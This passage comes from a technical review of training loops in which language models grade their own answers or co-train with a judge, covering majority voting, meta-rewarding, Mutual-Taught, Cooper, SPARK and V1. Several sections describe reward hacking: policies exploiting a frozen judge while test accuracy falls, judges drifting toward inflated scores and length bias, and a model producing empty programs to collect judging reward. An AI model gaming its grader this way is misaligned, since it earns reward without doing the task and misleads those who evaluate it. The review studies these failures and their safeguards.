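| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping rewards with probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$ shrinks the expected update but doesn't change its direction. The flips change the expected value of a reward $r$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$. Subtracting the average reward for the prompt removes the constant, which leaves the gold update scaled by $1-2\varepsilon$. The length rule, however, makes the same kind of mistake on every prompt, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the gold one.

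This may also explain why confidence is a worse reward than agreement. A confidence reward favours one style of answer everywhere, so its errors share a direction. In the same test, the corrected cosine was 0.997 for majority voting and 0.902 for the self-certainty reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine for self-certainty fell to 0.536, although most of that shortfall disappeared after correcting for answer length.

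### How voting can help at first and then collapse

Wilson and colleagues describe the match between votes and true answers as local because it holds for the next update at each checkpoint they examined, but full training runs with the two rewards still produce different results. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same prompts, once with each reward. By step 20, training on votes had raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 24 percentage points, and training on true answers had raised it by 26. But majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Most of the gain from voting was therefore sharpening, in which the model learned to give on the first try an answer it would already have chosen by majority.

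Sharpening explained only part of the improvement. Of 66 hard test problems on which the initial majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority by step 20, about three times the number expected from resampling alone. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come through the shared weights. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models are a favourable case, because they also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness.

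Shared weights make the collapse possible too. Sharpening each prompt separately would settle on a different answer for each and could never turn them all into 0. A policy that nearly always answers 0 is close to a resting point under either reward, but that point is stable only under majority vote. If a few samples give the right answer instead, true labels reward them and they become more common, whereas a vote gives them no reward and they become rarer.

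How a run gets there is less certain. One plausible route starts with the hardest prompts, where the model's answers are scattered. If the right answer has probability 0.05 and a default answer such as 0 has 0.08, the default can win the vote. When this happens on many prompts, the errors share a direction because each makes the same output more likely. The default then becomes more common on easier prompts and starts to win there too. This explanation would fit the early collapse on DAPO, the hardest of the three training sets. No one has tested it on these runs, and Wilson and colleagues didn't measure the direction of errors in a run that collapsed.

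Their measurements contain some warning signs. Errors from different steps of the vote run had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards, and they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. When vectors with an average cosine of 0.03 are added, their shared component outgrows the random part after about 33 steps, but the measurements cover only nine. The run lasted 26 steps and had no KL penalty. Its outputs became much more random after step 15, which Wilson and colleagues did not analyse. Shafayat and colleagues also saw near-random text after their collapse, so this could be an early stage of the same failure, though training without a KL penalty might also cause it.

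Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when mistakes are widely shared or when the model trains on the same prompts so many times that errors build up. Repetition may have contributed to the collapse that Rahman and colleagues observed, since 500 steps of 64 prompts is about 31 passes through their 1,024 problems. But training can collapse on fresh prompts too, since accuracy on DAPO peaked before the model had seen 10,000 of the 17,398 problems.

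They also recommend taking votes from the current policy, which conflicts with *Co-rewarding*'s use of a slow teacher, a moving average of the policy. At step 20, votes from the frozen initial model were right on 33% of prompts and current votes on 35%, but the frozen model's votes produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes. A moving average is less out of date than a frozen model, so it should lose less of the useful update, but slowing the teacher to make collapse harder will probably also slow learning.

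## Models that grade their own answers in words

Majority voting works only when answers can match exactly. Answers to open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, don't match, so the model has to grade them in words, as in loops of type (b). The sharpening result of Fu and colleagues can't be used to predict what happens in these loops, because a written grade need not follow the answer's probability. The outcome depends on how training on answers changes the model's grading.

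### The original procedure

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model wrote the example grades itself, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts, and the current model writes four answers to each.
2. The current model grades every answer three times, and the scores are averaged. A written rubric gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
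3. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a preference pair, unless their scores tie.
4. DPO trains the current model on the pairs, and the new model does both the answering and the grading in the next round.

The first of the paper's three iterations is supervised fine-tuning, so the model trained on its own verdicts only twice, on 3,964 and then 6,942 pairs.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (characters) |
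|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human answers only | not given | 65.1% | not given |
| Iteration 1: grading examples added | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Iteration 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Iteration 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and they too preferred the later models. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that answer length may explain part of the gain.

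The agreement column does not depend on GPT-4, since it compares the model's scores with human rankings of a fixed set of answers. Two rounds of self-training added 3.0 percentage points, whereas the grading examples had added 13.6. Most of the improvement in judging therefore came from outside labels, before the loop began. The loop also relied on another model, since Claude 2's comparisons of successive checkpoints determined when each round of training stopped.

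### Training the judging as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role. The model answers prompts, grades its answers, and acts as a *meta-judge*, which compares two of its written judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on grading examples, and then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to every prompt and graded each answer eleven times. To train the judge, the researchers took the answer whose eleven scores varied most, had the meta-judge compare the judgments of that answer in both orders, and paired the best judgment with the worst. They used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers in all four rounds and included pairs of judgments only in the first two.

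They also changed how answers were paired, because the judge favoured long ones. They chose the shortest of the answers with near-best scores as the preferred answer, and the longest of those with near-worst scores as the rejected one. The comparison run used the original self-rewarding procedure with the same length rule.

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Judge agreement, self-rewarding | Judge agreement, meta-rewarding |
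|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The win rates are corrected for length and come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's. Judge agreement is how often GPT-4 agreed that the judge's highest-scored answer was better than its lowest-scored one. By this measure, training the model to judge helped early on but gave no advantage by round 4. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, the meta-rewarding judge ended ahead, with 57.4% agreement compared with 53.0%, but each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last into the later rounds.

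The meta-judge developed strong biases after a single round. At the start it preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time, and one round later 98%. When two judgments gave the same score, the share of times it chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%. A meta-judge that nearly always picks the higher score trains the judge to give higher scores regardless of the answer's quality. The judge's average score for answers from the unchanged starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. As scores bunched near the maximum, the judge became less able to tell answers apart. The researchers say the position bias held back further improvement in the third round.

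Without the length rule, answers in round 4 averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003. The meta-judge also tended to choose longer judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, reran meta-rewarding on the same starting model with different prompts. The gains levelled off sooner. The length-corrected win rate was 34.2%, 36.4% and 37.5% in rounds one to three. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder technical questions, it was 27.7%, 27.0% and 27.9%, so nearly all the improvement came in the first round.

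### How judging can improve without outside labels

One explanation is that answering and judging share weights. Let $L_A$ be a loss that measures how badly the model answers and $L_J$ one that measures how badly it judges. A training step of size $\eta$ on answers moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_A$, which changes the judging loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_J.$$

Learning to answer better also improves judging if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, but makes it worse if they point in opposite directions. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this for sufficiently small steps in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They also measured the gradients across layers and attention heads and found them generally aligned when the training signal for answers was reliable.

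Their training runs are less conclusive about judging. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds on safety prompts and used GPT-5 as the standard for both answering and judging. The share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and the share of the model's own verdicts that matched GPT-5's, which they call *self-reward fidelity*, rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. But the grades were pass or fail, so a judge that passed every answer would have matched GPT-5 89.9% of the time at the start and 92.2% at the end, more often than the model did. Fidelity can therefore rise just because there are fewer bad answers to detect. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed test set, so their 3-point gain is better evidence that judging improved. They suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better.

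The other explanation is that judging is easier than generating, just as checking a proof can be easier than finding one. But the loop only requires the judge to pick the better answer more often than chance when the model's own answers differ in quality. Suppose the model answers correctly 60% of the time and grades two of its answers to the same prompt. One is right and the other wrong in 48% of such pairs. If the judge picks the right one in 80% of those cases, the preferred answer is correct 74.4% of the time, which gives the policy something to learn from. If it picks at random, the figure stays at 60%.

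None of these studies measures whether judging is easier for models than answering. In mathematics it may not be, since spotting an error in a solution can take as much skill as avoiding it. Yuan and colleagues saw little improvement on mathematics and logical reasoning, which they attributed to seed prompts that contained little of either. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* addresses the same weakness by having the model judge solutions step by step.

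### How judging can get worse

Shared weights can also turn a small error into a large one. Zhu and colleagues tested this by reversing some of Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts before training. With 5% reversed, which lowered initial fidelity to 80.6%, the share of good answers rose by only 0.3 points over three rounds. With 15% reversed and fidelity at 72.1%, it fell by 13.3 points. They then repeated that run but froze the judge after an identical first update. After that update, the share of good answers fell by 12.8 points with the changing judge and by only 0.1 with the frozen one. The bad labels directly lowered the share by about half a point, and the changing judge caused almost all the rest of the drop.

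A loop can fail in this way even when nobody introduces errors deliberately. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3-4B all improved on the unaltered data, but Llama-3.2-3B's share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. It had started out writing almost as well as Llama-3.1-8B but was a much weaker judge, with an initial fidelity of 71.8% compared with 84.8%. Zhu and colleagues find that the fidelity at which improvement turns into decline varies with the model and task, so these figures don't give a general threshold.

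*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to favour its own style over equally good answers in another style. Zhu and colleagues list it among the known distortions of language-model judges, but none of these experiments measured it directly. To test for it, researchers would need to collect pairs of answers that outside readers rate equally, one from the judge's own model and one from another, and count how often the judge picks its own model's answer.

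In the basic procedure, some of this bias cancels. If the judge adds half a point to everything its own model writes, both answers in a pair get the bonus and their order stays the same. The bias matters when some samples are more typical of the model than others, because the loop then rewards typical answers and starts to resemble the confidence rewards of type (a). It also matters when a pair combines answers from different models, as in some of the methods below.

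Loss of contrast has firmer evidence. As the policy improves and its answers become less varied, the best and worst of its samples grow alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the original procedure on Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its initial size, while the model's internal representations of them became more similar. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

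$$-\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big),$$

where $m$ is the difference between the implied rewards of the two answers. If $y_w$ and $y_l$ are nearly the same, the two terms in the last bracket nearly cancel and little learning signal remains. Wang and colleagues call this a collapse of training, but a vanishing gradient by itself only makes the policy stop. In their run the win rate was still rising in the fourth round, from 17.1% to 19.7%.

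The greater danger is that bias decides more of the labels as the real differences between answers shrink. Suppose one answer is truly better by 0.9 points and the judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge then prefers the better answer 90% of the time. If it also gives the worse answer an extra 0.2 points for being longer, that falls only to 84%. But if the true difference is 0.1 points, the judge picks the better answer 56% of the time without the length bonus and 44% with it. A bias that did little harm in the first round can therefore reverse the training signal later, even if the judge hasn't changed.

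### Keeping the judge consistent

CREAM, a method from 2025, compares the current model's ranking of the answers with the previous model's and trusts the labels only as far as the two agree. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the agreement sets the weights of the usual DPO loss and of the same loss with the pair reversed. With agreement $w$ between 0 and 1, the loss for one pair is

$$-w\log\sigma(m)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-m),$$

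which is lowest at $m=\log\frac{w}{1-w}$. An agreement of 0.9 therefore limits the difference in implied reward to about 2.2, and an agreement of 0.5 means that the pair teaches nothing. Plain DPO has no such limit and keeps pushing the two answers apart.

This reduces the effect of random grading errors, which differ between models. It can't detect an error that both models make, and successive versions of one model are likely to share most of their biases. Zhu and colleagues ran three-round stress tests with training prompts altered to make self-grading unreliable, and CREAM also collapsed.

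They propose protecting the judging directly. At the start of each round, their method takes 16 question–answer pairs and computes how each weight affects the model's verdict on them. It then halves the part of every update that lies in those directions. When the prompts were not tampered with, 84.4% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers were good after three rounds, compared with 45.4% without the protection, though this was still below its starting level. The three models that had been improving finished only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than without the protection. This supports the view that damage to the judge caused most of the small model's decline, although the method also makes updates smaller, which could itself have helped.

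### Borrowing answers from past and future models

Wang and colleagues try to restore the contrast instead. In each round of their method, the current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the current model grades them all. The method pairs the current model's best answer with the worst answer from either model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which answers the same prompts. If the current model scores one of these new answers above its own best, the new answer replaces it as the preferred answer in the pair. The current model then trains on the revised pairs to start the next round.

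Each round of this method trains two models, so the paper compares two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. GPT-4o graded the benchmark answers, and the figures are the best from any round.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | AlpacaEval 2, temporal | Arena-Hard, ordinary | Arena-Hard, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 29.4% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.9% | 33.7% | 38.9% | 40.1% |
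| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% | 35.9% | 21.5% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 35.2% | 12.8% | 15.7% |

The gains are large for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but small for the 70-billion one. Most of the benefit comes from the past model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 29.1% on AlpacaEval 2 after four rounds with past answers but no future model, almost as high as with the full method.

Old answers keep the gradient from vanishing, but they don't make the grades more accurate. A judge biased toward its own current style will also tend to score the original model's answers lower, so the scores can't be used to separate that bias from real progress. In ordinary self-rewarding, the fading contrast at least slows a policy that is getting worse, and this method removes that safeguard.

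A better judge helped however the pairs were formed. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with Auto-J, a separate grading model, the 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter policy grading itself, and the 13-billion version did clearly better. But a separate judge isn't always an improvement. In the first round of the meta-rewarding experiments, grades from a 34-billion-parameter reward model led to a length-corrected win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the model's own grades. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

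### A separate judge that learns from the policy's progress

Mutual-Taught, Shi and colleagues' method, uses a separate reward model but no new outside labels. The reward model ranks the policy's answers, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs. The old and updated policies then both answer a fresh set of prompts. The reward model is trained to score the updated policy's answer to each prompt higher, on the assumption that the update was an improvement.

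The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and an established 8-billion-parameter reward model. They split about 60,000 prompts into three parts, for a policy update, a reward-model update and a second policy update. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, graded by GPT-4, rose from 23.1% to 38.4% and then 54.1%. Three rounds of DPO against the original reward model reached 47.2%, even though the policy trained on all three parts. Repeating the whole procedure gave further gains when the improved models generated the data and training restarted from the original weights.

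The reward model also improved on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, so this result doesn't depend on GPT-4's taste.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| After one update | 98.3 | 63.9 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 85.8 |
| After two updates | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 87.0 |

The whole average gain comes from reasoning, since the changes in the other three categories cancel out. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the policy's strength in reasoning, which would make its before-and-after pairs more reliable there. The updated reward model also helped a policy it hadn't learned from. One round of DPO brought Mistral-7B to a length-corrected win rate of 46.8% with the updated reward model and 42.0% with the original.

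The weak point is the assumption that later answers are better. If the policy has found a flaw in the reward model, its later answers exploit that flaw and the reward model learns to prefer them. This kind of persistent bias causes endless drift in the two-number model of an agreeing pair.

Several safeguards work against this. Training stops if no checkpoint wins at least 60% of comparisons with the previous policy, and the method discards pairs in which the later answer scores much lower. But the current reward model makes both checks, so they miss flaws that raise its scores. A stronger safeguard is to start every reward-model update from the original weights and include comparisons labelled by the original reward model. This keeps the reward model close to the original, which helps only to the extent that the original was accurate. Shi and colleagues warn that the policy may still over-optimise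 if the rounds continue indefinitely.

### When the grader shares the judge's tastes

Most of the gains above are measured by a GPT-4 model's preferences. If the grader and the training judge both give higher scores to confident openings or long lists, the policy can learn to produce them and win more comparisons without becoming more useful. Length correction adjusts for only one such bias.

The overlap is closest in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. They trained their judge to grade on 1,871 examples, chosen because GPT-4o's ranking matched the original ratings, and then used GPT-4o to grade the final results. In the meta-rewarding experiments, GPT-4 assessed both the answers and most of the judging. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 for both, so if GPT-5 misjudged which answers were safe, the error would affect both their measure of answer quality and their measure of fidelity.

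On tests with fixed answers, where a grader's preferences can't inflate the scores, the models improved less or got worse. From Yuan and colleagues' first model to their third, the GPT-4 win rate doubled, but accuracy fell from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and from 35.5% to 31.9% on the factual questions of Natural Questions. Temporal self-rewarding raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 53.0% to 56.3%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary procedure, a much smaller advantage than when GPT-4o judged the answers. These tests don't cover everything people want from a chat assistant.

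### A fixed constitution and a changing reader

Developers can also write down principles for answers and have a language model apply them. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a language model's feedback on answers is used to train a separate reward model, which then stays fixed while the policy trains against it. That final stage isn't a coupled loop, but it would become one if the current policy applied the principles again in every round.

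The text then stays the same, but every update to the policy can change how the policy interprets it. This happened in the meta-rewarding experiment, where the average score rose by more than half a point even though the rubric's wording never changed and the graded answers all came from the same starting model. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75, although the rubric allows only whole points.

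An equal rise in every score would be harmless, because preference pairs depend only on the order of the scores. But near the top of a five-point scale, good answers have less room to rise than poor ones, so the differences between their scores shrink. A change in how the judge weighs its principles could be worse, because it can reverse the order while the average score stays the same.

A rubric's wording also affects how closely a model's grades match human judgment. Yuan and colleagues gave the same fine-tuned model two five-point rubrics, one that added up points for separate qualities and one that described five levels of overall quality. The model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with the first and 26.6% with the second. A constitution can make the intended standard public and easy to revise, but applying it consistently over time requires a fixed judge or outside labels,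 such as human verdicts or checkable answers.

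## Judges corrected by human labels or checkable answers

Outside labels can correct a judge that has gone wrong together with the policy. People can label answers to any kind of prompt, but their time is expensive. Programs can check answers cheaply, but only on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where developers have a reference answer or tests. Whether either source of labels helps depends on whether the labels cover the answers the policy now writes and whether the policy can still respond to a corrected judge.

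### New comparisons in every round

Wolf and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of overoptimisation over several rounds of RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Nearly every configuration ran with eight random seeds, and one ran with four.

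The reward model could train on the newest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds so far, or all the comparisons so far. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting checkpoint passed about 200 nats (the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms). By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even past that point with all three choices of training data.

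A fourth-round reward model trained only on the newest comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, so it did better because its labels covered more relevant answers. Pooling all 4,000 comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample of 1,000 was only slightly better than the newest 1,000, which suggests that pooling helped more by adding labels than by preserving old ones. The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever comparisons were used.

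Pooling the data makes each round of reward-model training take more compute than the last, so Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights worked no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

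The policy's starting point mattered as much as the judge's data. The most reliable choice was to restart every round from the original fine-tuned checkpoint, as Bai and colleagues did when they first used iterated RLHF in 2022. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved every time with the same method of sampling comparisons.

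Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recovery to falling entropy. When a policy's answers hardly vary, it rarely samples a better one, so even an accurate new judge has little to reward. They also tried starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights. Average performance then improved steadily, but the seeds that had overoptimised most didn't recover. Restarting discards what the policy has learned and limits how much it can improve in one round.

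The judge's scores also still differed from the gold model's in ways that the averages didn't show. Wolf and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance and compared their full distributions. The distributions grew more alike as the policy's answers became more like those in the judge's training data, but in every round they grew less alike again at higher KL divergence.

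The study used very small models and a simulated labeller, so its results may not hold for production systems. Wolf and colleagues justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve, but that finding came from a single round. The simulated labeller applies one unchanging standard, whereas people disagree and make mistakes. The gold score is also the output of a reward model, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that people would prefer the answers.

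### Can repeated retraining settle?

A policy trained against a reward model with weights $\phi$ produces answers with distribution $D(\phi)$. The pair is at a resting point if retraining the reward model on $D(\phi)$ gives $\phi$ again. Wolf and colleagues connect this to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A theorem from that field guarantees that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining converges exponentially fast.

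Suppose the reward model's weights are off by a distance $\Delta$, and this shifts the answers by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. If the gradient of the reward model's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of shift in the answers, the gradient changes by at most $L\varepsilon\Delta$. If the loss also has curvature of at least $\gamma$ in every direction, its minimum moves by at most $(L\varepsilon/\gamma)\Delta$. The error therefore shrinks every round if $L\varepsilon<\gamma$. This condition extends $|pq|<1$, from the simplified loop with long rounds, to many weights.

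Wolf and colleagues warn that $\varepsilon$ is generally not under control, because PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy. A weak KL penalty does little to prevent this. If two judges' scores never differ by more than $\delta$, the log-probability of an answer under the best policy for a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ can still change by up to $2\delta/\beta$. They used $\beta=0.0001$, so a score difference of 0.01 allows a change of up to 200. The limited number of PPO steps probably restrained the policy more than the penalty did.

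The theorem also assumes that the next policy depends only on the current judge. This holds, apart from random variation, when training restarts from a fixed checkpoint, but not when it continues from the last policy, because the result then also depends on earlier judges.

### A learned judge with a rule behind it

On tasks with checkable answers, a program can replace the human labeller. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, an answer typically gets a reward of 1 if it matches the reference or passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

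A simple rule can miss correct answers, which is one reason to train a judge as well. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify, a rule-based checker for mathematics. When it accepted an answer, it was right 96% of the time, but it recognised only 63% of the correct answers because many used a format it couldn't parse. The paper's judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that receives the reference answer along with the solution, matched the true label on 89.4% of test cases, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

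Cooper updates both models in every training step:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, the judge scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. The rule-based checker picks out a correct solution, and an assistant model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer. The checker confirms that the new answer fails, and the judge then trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

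This design uses the checker only where it is reliable, since nearly everything the checker accepts is correct. If a problem yields no valid pair, the judge skips it. Average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Learned judge, frozen | 29.2% | 24.8% |
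| Learned judge, updated every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper lists an average of 38.9% for the frozen judge with the Qwen model, but the five scores in that row average 29.2%. With the frozen judge, the policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while its accuracy on test problems fell sharply. With the updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5.

Both judges started from the same weights, so the updates prevented the collapse. They hardly changed the judge's accuracy on the fixed test, which stayed near 89.7%. The policy had collapsed against a frozen judge with almost the same accuracy, so high accuracy on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence that a policy can't exploit a judge.

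It is less clear how the updates closed the loopholes. Hong and colleagues say that the judge adapts its decision boundaries as the policy changes. But the judge's negative examples are edited versions of correct solutions, so it doesn't train directly on the policy outputs that exploit it. Its advantage over the rule-based checker is also only half a percentage point for each model, so where a good checker exists, most of the benefit is available without a learned judge.

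### One model that answers and judges

Other methods train a single model as both policy and judge. Ordinary training with verifiable rewards discards the model's answers after one update. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) instead turns those answers and their correctness labels into additional exercises, in which the model judges whether one answer is correct, chooses the better of two, or repairs a wrong one. The exercises need no extra labelling and always use answers from the current policy.

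They tested SPARK on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text.

| Training | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | Average on four judging scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 |
| GRPO on answering | 55.2 | 50.0 |
| GRPO on judging | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| GRPO on both | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise SPARK's gains over the untrained model, which are 9.7 points in mathematics and 12.1 in judging. Its gains over GRPO on answering alone are 3.6 and 4.1 points. The middle rows also show that practice in either answering or judging improved the other skill. Most of the improvement in judging from practice in answering came from judging mathematical answers to questions about images, where the score rose from 35.5 to 62.1.

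Liu and colleagues reward the policy by comparing its answers with reference answers, and the model's own verdicts don't affect that reward. This is safer than rewarding the policy with its own verdicts, because a mistake in judging can't turn directly into a reward. Liu and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which better judging produces better gradients for the policy, but with this reward, better judging can help the policy only through the shared weights, or after training, when the model uses it to check and revise its answers.

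It can still go wrong through the shared weights. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Tests determine the reward for writing. For judging, the model gives each program in a pair a score $v_i$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$r=\tfrac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbf 1\big(|v_i-y_i|\le0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big),$$

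where $y_i$ is 1 if the program passes all tests and 0 if it doesn't. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ removes the reward for any score more than 0.2 from the truth. Without it, a score of 0.5 for everything would always earn half the maximum. A bold score earns no more than that on average until it is right more than half the time, and Singh and colleagues found that the model learned to play safe.

They also guard against a failure in which the model writes empty programs. If a pair contains two wrong programs, the model gets the full judging reward by scoring both near zero. This is easiest when the programs are empty or obviously broken, so the shared model may start to produce such programs. The tests can't correct this once every attempt at a problem fails, because attempts with equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. The result resembles the collapse under majority voting.

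The remedy is to train the model's judging only on pairs that include at least one correct program. A model that writes only empty programs then has no pairs to judge and earns no judging reward. This removes the incentive to settle on empty programs without changing the reward for writing.

After 150 steps, the jointly trained model solved more problems at the first attempt than a model trained only to write programs. The difference was 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 8.7 points on the 165 problems of CodeContests. The jointly trained model did better even though it made half as many attempts at writing per problem, because the other half of the budget went to judging. Comparing programs in pairs also worked better than scoring them one at a time. When each model chose among 16 of its own programs on the earlier version of LiveCodeBench,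 the one trained on pairs reached 53.9% and the one trained on single scores reached 47.4%.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model to judge programs that the initial model had written before the run. The final model did worse on every benchmark than one trained to judge its own current programs. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that labels are more useful when the answers are newer.

### A failed test of recycled answers

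In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tried to apply SPARK's approach to programming. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 short Python problems, once with test results as the only signal and once with additional exercises built from the same programs. Both runs updated only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights making up about 1% of the model. The table compares the runs after five rounds.

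| | Untrained | Tests only | Tests and recycled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the untrained model | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Pass rate in training | not given | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| First-attempt success on HumanEval | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| First-attempt success on 100 held-out Python problems | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
| Average length of training solutions, in tokens | not given | about 180 | 95 |

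With the additional exercises, the policy moved about 34 times as far in KL divergence but did no better on new problems. One round later, its pass rate in training had risen to 69.6%, but its HumanEval score was still below that of the untrained model. The rising training score was therefore a misleading measure of progress, even though it came from real tests.

The difference in accuracy is much less certain than the difference in movement. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gap of 2.6 points is about four problems. Batjargal and Tomuro also ran each condition with only one random seed. The run with tests alone reached 81.6% in the fourth round before falling back to its starting level, which shows how much the score fluctuates. The ratio of 34 is so large partly because training on tests alone barely moved the policy.

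The result is weak evidence on whether learning to judge harms a policy. The main added exercise was repair, in which the model was given a failing program with its error message and trained to output a correct one. Repair had 20 times the weight of choosing between two programs, and the experiment left out judging single programs. The model didn't get better at repair either. It fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 after. The extra exercises also added training steps, and no control run used tests alone for the same number of steps.

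Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that the short targets of the judging exercise pulled the policy towards shorter output. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the exercise had so little weight. The repair targets could also explain it, since the target was the dataset's reference solution when no sampled program had passed the tests, and copying a terse style from it could shorten the policy's own programs. Batjargal and Tomuro propose separate adapters for writing and judging, but haven't tested them.

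### Adding the model's own ratings

The policy's reward in SPARK and V1 comes only from outside checks. Two other systems add rewards that the model gives itself, but outside labels still correct part of its behaviour.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, mix three kinds of task in the same training run:

- Mathematics and programming problems, with a program that checks the answers.
- Sets of answers that people or AI models have already ranked. The model scores the answers and earns a reward for putting them in the right order.
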